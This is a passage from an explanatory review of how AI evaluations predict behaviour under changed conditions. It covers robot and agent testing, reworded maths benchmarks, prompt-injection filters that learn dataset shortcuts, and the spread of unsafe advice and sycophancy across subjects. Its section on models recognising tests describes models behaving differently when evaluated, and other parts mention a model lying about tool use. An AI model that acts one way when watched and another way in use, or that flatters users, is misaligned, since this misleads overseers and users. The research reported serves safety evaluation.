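Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 real trials to check the predictions for two controllers in twelve changed conditions. On average, predicted and actual success rates differed by 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that the higher table would lower success rates far more than the person would. Predictions that are off by an average of 19 points are too inaccurate to show whether a robot is reliable enough to use, but they can be good enough for choosing what to test next.

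The predictions were also useful for choosing new training data. The researchers collected demonstrations in the three conditions where predicted performance was worst and retrained a controller on them. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold in some conditions for which they had collected no new data.

The method can only account for what a picture shows. A heavier object that looks the same, or a motor that responds late, would not change the first picture, so the prediction would not change either. People still have to choose which edits to try.

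### Predicting failure from predicted episodes

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches a large space of starting conditions for ones that make an agent fail. The researchers tested three simulated agents: a car that parks, a humanoid that has to stay upright, and a small car that steers by camera. Their method uses the log of the agent's own training to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Given a new condition, such as a road layout, the world model predicts several whole episodes step by step, including the agent's actions. The condition's failure score depends on how often these episodes end badly. The researchers then run the conditions that seem most likely to cause failure in the real simulator.

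The table shows how well the scores separated failures from successes, and how many new failures each kind of predictor's best search found in 50 simulator runs. The rival predictors compute a failure score directly from the starting condition.

| Agent | AUC, familiar conditions | AUC, shifted conditions | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best rival predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 0.82 | 0.63 (new parking spaces), 0.81 (more extreme starting positions) | 14.5 | 11.2 |
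| Humanoid | 0.80 | 0.77–0.78 (more extreme starting heights) | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Camera-steered car | 0.83 | 0.75 (more winding roads) | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The parking car failed in only 1.4% of ordinary conditions, and random testing found fewer than one failure in 50 runs. Finding 14 or 15 failures therefore saves many test runs, even though most of the suspicious conditions were harmless. The advantage over rival predictors was clear for the two cars but could be due to chance for the humanoid.

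These scores rank conditions but don't estimate how often the agent will fail. The researchers deliberately showed the world model extra failures during training, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% risk. The ranking also got worse in most of the shifted conditions, because the world model is also learned and has its own training range. For parking spaces missing from the log, its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for a much simpler predictor.

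Xu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulators. They confirmed that the simulated agents failed under certain conditions, but nobody has checked whether a physical car or robot would fail under the same conditions.

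## Language models on reworded questions, unfamiliar tasks and real use

It is much harder to check whether a language model was trained on a test question than whether a household robot was trained on data from a particular kitchen. A language model learns to produce text from an enormous collection of it. That collection usually includes a large part of the public web, so it may contain published test questions and their answers. Researchers therefore often change a question's details, because a model that can solve the problem should still get it right when the names and numbers are different.

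### School mathematics with new details

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that require only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions. Changing only the names lowered accuracy a little, and changing the numbers lowered it more.

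Mirzadeh and colleagues then added clauses that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in one case by more than 65 percentage points. They suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

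Later work has weakened both results. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined the effect of changing names and numbers on 20 of the models. The 5,000 new problems come from only 100 originals, and a model that fails on one version of a problem will probably fail on the others too. Once the researchers allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for the effect in half of those 8 models. But with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

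At least one newer model loses little accuracy after such changes. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 of the new versions. The model solved 96.6% of them, compared with 97.9% of the originals.

The results with irrelevant clauses are harder to interpret. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a rerun from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as far as in the original study, where GPT-4o had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the problems. One rejected clause gave last month's sale price of an item, which left two prices to choose from. On the 117 approved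 problems, the models lost at most 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so progress since then can't explain why its losses nearly disappeared. Many of the original failures may have been reasonable readings of unclear questions. The check may also have made the test too easy, because a language model is likely to keep the clauses that don't mislead language models. Claude Opus 4.6 was a less strict checker and kept 36% of the clauses, but even then the losses could have been due to chance.

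*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original problems. When the researchers added distracting material, performance collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model. The stronger models also handled most changes in format and wording.

### Harder problems

Larger changes still separate the best models from the rest. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or weaving two problems together. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped well, while the average accuracy of open models fell by up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised problems, so its score doesn't measure its mathematical ability.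 *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded school problems. The accuracy of small models fell by 9% to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

A model with a stable average score can still fail on particular problems. In one example from the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), rewording a competition problem reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%. Adding typing errors to another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these examples to show that their changes could disrupt a model, so the examples don't indicate how common such drops are.

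Irrelevant material also lowers accuracy more on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and kept them private. Thirty-eight models answered each problem five times with an irrelevant passage and five times without it. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length by default lost about as much accuracy as models that cannot. The models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included.

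Near-perfect scores on school mathematics don't contradict this result, because a model that loses two points on easy problems could lose twelve on problems near the limit of its ability. The models solved 58.7% of the economics problems without the irrelevant passage. A fall of 12.3 points from there is a fall of 0.31 on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 100%. The same probit fall would take a model from 97.9% to 95.8%.

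The objection about unclear questions may apply here too. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data, so few people can check whether some of the passages would also mislead a careful economist.

### Rating what a question demands

Rewording questions tests whether a model can solve a familiar kind of problem in a new form, but not whether it will succeed at a different kind of task. A model's average score on one benchmark is also weak evidence of success at a different task, because the average mixes easy and hard questions that call for different abilities.

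In Recht and colleagues' explanation of accuracy on the line, every model has one skill and every picture has one difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use 18 scales instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe the levels of each demand, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. The demands include logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual the question is.
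2. Have a language model use these descriptions to rate every question. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. Give the questions to the model under study and fit a curve to its success rate at each level of a demand, leaving out questions that demand more of anything else. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

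The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile. For a simplified example with four scales, suppose that a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands much more of the second ability than the model has, an explanation that a benchmark average could not provide.

To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of decision trees for each of 15 language models. Each forest estimates the probability that its model will answer a question correctly, based on the question's 18 ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

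| Questions to predict | AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

Forecasting the model's average score for every question would give an AUC of 0.5. A rival method, a language model trained to predict success directly from the question's text, did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings seem to carry over better because they describe what a question requires rather than how it is worded.

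The forecasts still got worse on new benchmarks, especially the forecasts for reasoning models, where AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues suggest that 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands, so a new benchmark can require extrapolation. The benchmarks also had too few questions that were hard for the best models. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model they studied, solved 84% of the questions, which left relatively few failures to learn from. Today's leading models are far stronger, so useful profiles for them would require much harder questions.

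The method needs the new questions in order to rate them, but it doesn't need the model's answers, so it is useful for deciding whether to give a model a particular job. It can't account for a demand that none of the scales measures.

### Filters that recognised their datasets

Developers often use a filter to catch malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. A malicious prompt might be a hidden instruction in an email that tells an AI assistant to forward private messages. In published tests, these filters often have an AUC above 0.99.

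In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much those scores depend on familiar sources. The study combined about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Its filters were simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity as it processed a prompt. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets, with a leave-one-condition-out test, with each dataset as a condition.

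| Language model that the filter reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four filters had similar, nearly perfect scores in cross-validation, but the two Qwen filters did much worse than the Llama filter on unfamiliar datasets. Results also differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The Llama filter caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset it had not trained on, while the smallest Qwen filter caught none of them. On another dataset, the Llama filter's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when its training data excluded prompts from the same source. On a third, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

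Several datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a filter could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. One of the harmless datasets, for example, consisted of emails from the energy company Enron. A filter could learn from it that text laid out like an office email is safe, which is a dangerous rule if attackers hide instructions in emails. Fomin trained another classifier to identify each prompt's source from the same kind of internal activity, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

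Fomin retrained the filter with one dataset left out at a time to see which features it relied on. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 each lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out, so their usefulness depended on the dataset in question.

This doesn't prove that such shortcuts caused the drop in AUC. Removing the 14 features barely changed the results, because other features replaced them. Removing the directions in the internal activity that best identified the source lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, but the effect ranged from a 21-point gain on one dataset to a 34-point loss on another. The signals that identify a source seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply delete the source signals. Seven standard remedies, including some from research on learning across conditions, did not close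 the gap either.

Leaving out datasets exposes this weakness only if the datasets differ in the right way. In 2025 Štefánik and colleagues tested how well accuracy on various unfamiliar datasets revealed known shortcuts in question-answering models. Some datasets revealed them much better than others, and some were less informative than an ordinary test on familiar data. One reason was that the same shortcuts worked in the unfamiliar datasets, as with the chest tubes in X-rays from different hospitals.

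Fomin also points out that leaving out datasets doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, as the opponents trained against KataGo did.

### Unsafe advice in one subject and in others

Because of problems such as goal misgeneralisation, developers need to predict how a model will behave as well as how skilled it will be. For example, they may want to know whether a model that gives unsafe medical advice will also give unsafe advice about electrical repairs.

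Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested this with five open language models in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They trained the models to imitate unsafe answers in one subject, either medicine or extreme sports. Another AI model then judged how often their answers were unsafe in that subject and in others, such as cooking and cybersecurity. The researchers repeated this with many training settings and ran similar experiments with sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them even when they are wrong.

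For each pair of subjects, they plotted the two rates against each other on the probit scale and fitted a line:

probit of rate in new subject = α + β × (probit of rate in training subject)

Miller and colleagues used the same method for the accuracy of image classifiers. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, its probit there is 1, so the line predicts a probit of 0.1 in the new subject, or 54% unsafe answers. If the model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, the line predicts 31%.

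One line usually fitted the results of all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis. Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones, so the researchers also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth model's results.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² for the fifth model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
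| Tests with a negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median typical error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

A negative R² means the line's predictions were worse than using the fifth model's own average for every training run. The predictions for sycophancy look much better by R², but the typical errors in percentage points were almost the same. R² compares the errors with how much the actual rates vary, so it can be very low when those rates hardly change. The lowest R² was −6.81, although the typical error in that case was 14 points.

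With an error of 10 points, the forecasts can distinguish a model that rarely gives unsafe advice in a new subject from one that often does, but they can't establish that unsafe advice is rare enough for public use. They also require earlier measurements in the new subject, because the researchers held out one model at a time, never a whole subject. Someone who had tested only medical and cooking advice could not use the researchers' line to predict how often a model gives unsafe advice about cybersecurity.

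Most changes to the training settings moved a model along the line, reducing unsafe advice in other subjects mainly by reducing it in the training subject too. Restricting training to the last few layers made the line for unsafe advice flatter. The researchers compared runs that trained early layers with runs that trained late layers, pairing runs with similar rates of unsafe advice in the training subject. When both rates were at least 50%, the late-layer run's rate in other subjects was typically 28 percentage points lower. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which spread almost completely to other subjects in either case.

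As with sepsis, the measured rate depends heavily on the definition. The judge classified 25.4% of one large set of answers as unsafe under the researchers' usual instructions, but only 4.3% under a stricter definition from earlier work. The results followed a line under both definitions, but a line fitted to rates under one can't predict rates under the other.

These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers had trained them to misbehave. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model that behaves well in developers' tests will behave well in public use.

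### When a model can recognise a test

A language model whose conduct is being tested may notice signs of the test, such as an artificial scenario or an implausibly convenient opportunity to break a rule. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

This breaks exchangeability, because if a model can tell tests from real use, every tested condition has a feature that real use lacks. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but never in conversations that look like tests. It will pass 299 tests in a row, and the earlier formula will put its failure rate below 1%. That figure is correct for conversations that look like tests. Running thousands more tests would lower it without making it more accurate for real conversations.

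A model may act more cautiously in tests than in real use without intending to deceive anyone, because its training may have rewarded caution more consistently in artificial-looking situations than in ordinary ones. The error can also go the other way, if a contrived scenario prompts behaviour that would hardly ever occur in real use. Varying the subject, wording or difficulty of the tests doesn't fix either error if they all still look like tests.

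### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to build the tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers have the new model continue past conversations between users and earlier models, and count how often it misbehaves to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, they can compare the forecast with the rate in its actual conversations.

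OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in this way, including lying about tool use and producing prohibited sexual content. It used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used like this, and removed identifying details automatically. These users may differ from those who refuse, so even this sample is not a random draw from all conversations.

A LessWrong post with the same title gives results for GPT-5.4. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests built from challenging prompts did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Challenging prompts are useful for finding failures, but conversations chosen for their difficulty are a poor sample of what users will do. The simulated conversations were also much closer to real use than traditional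 tests were on measures of whether a model classifies a conversation as a test.

Predicting the direction of a large change is easier than predicting a rate. Measuring rare behaviour also requires many conversations. By the same formula as before, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 replies without a failure. A company with OpenAI's traffic could collect that many, but the judge that checks the replies would also have to make very few mistakes.

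Old conversations can't include uses that people discover only once they have the new model. To measure how changes in use affect its forecasts, OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that is two to three years older than current traffic. The forecasts from WildChat were still informative, so outside researchers can make rough forecasts without private data. The WildChat forecasts were worst where use had changed the most, particularly for technical work and for agents, which carry out tasks by using tools.

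Agents are harder to simulate than chat models. A chat model only has to produce the next reply, but an agent may search a website, read the result and act on it. If the new model searches for something different from the old one, the recorded result no longer fits, and the researchers have to generate a plausible replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* identifies making these replacements realistic as a central challenge, but its results suggest that researchers can do so even for complex tasks.

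OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, then built new tests from those incidents. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which suggests that the tests measured something relevant. But OpenAI also added monitoring and other safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Tests based on past incidents may also miss new kinds of failure, just as practising against known attacks left KataGo vulnerable to new ones.
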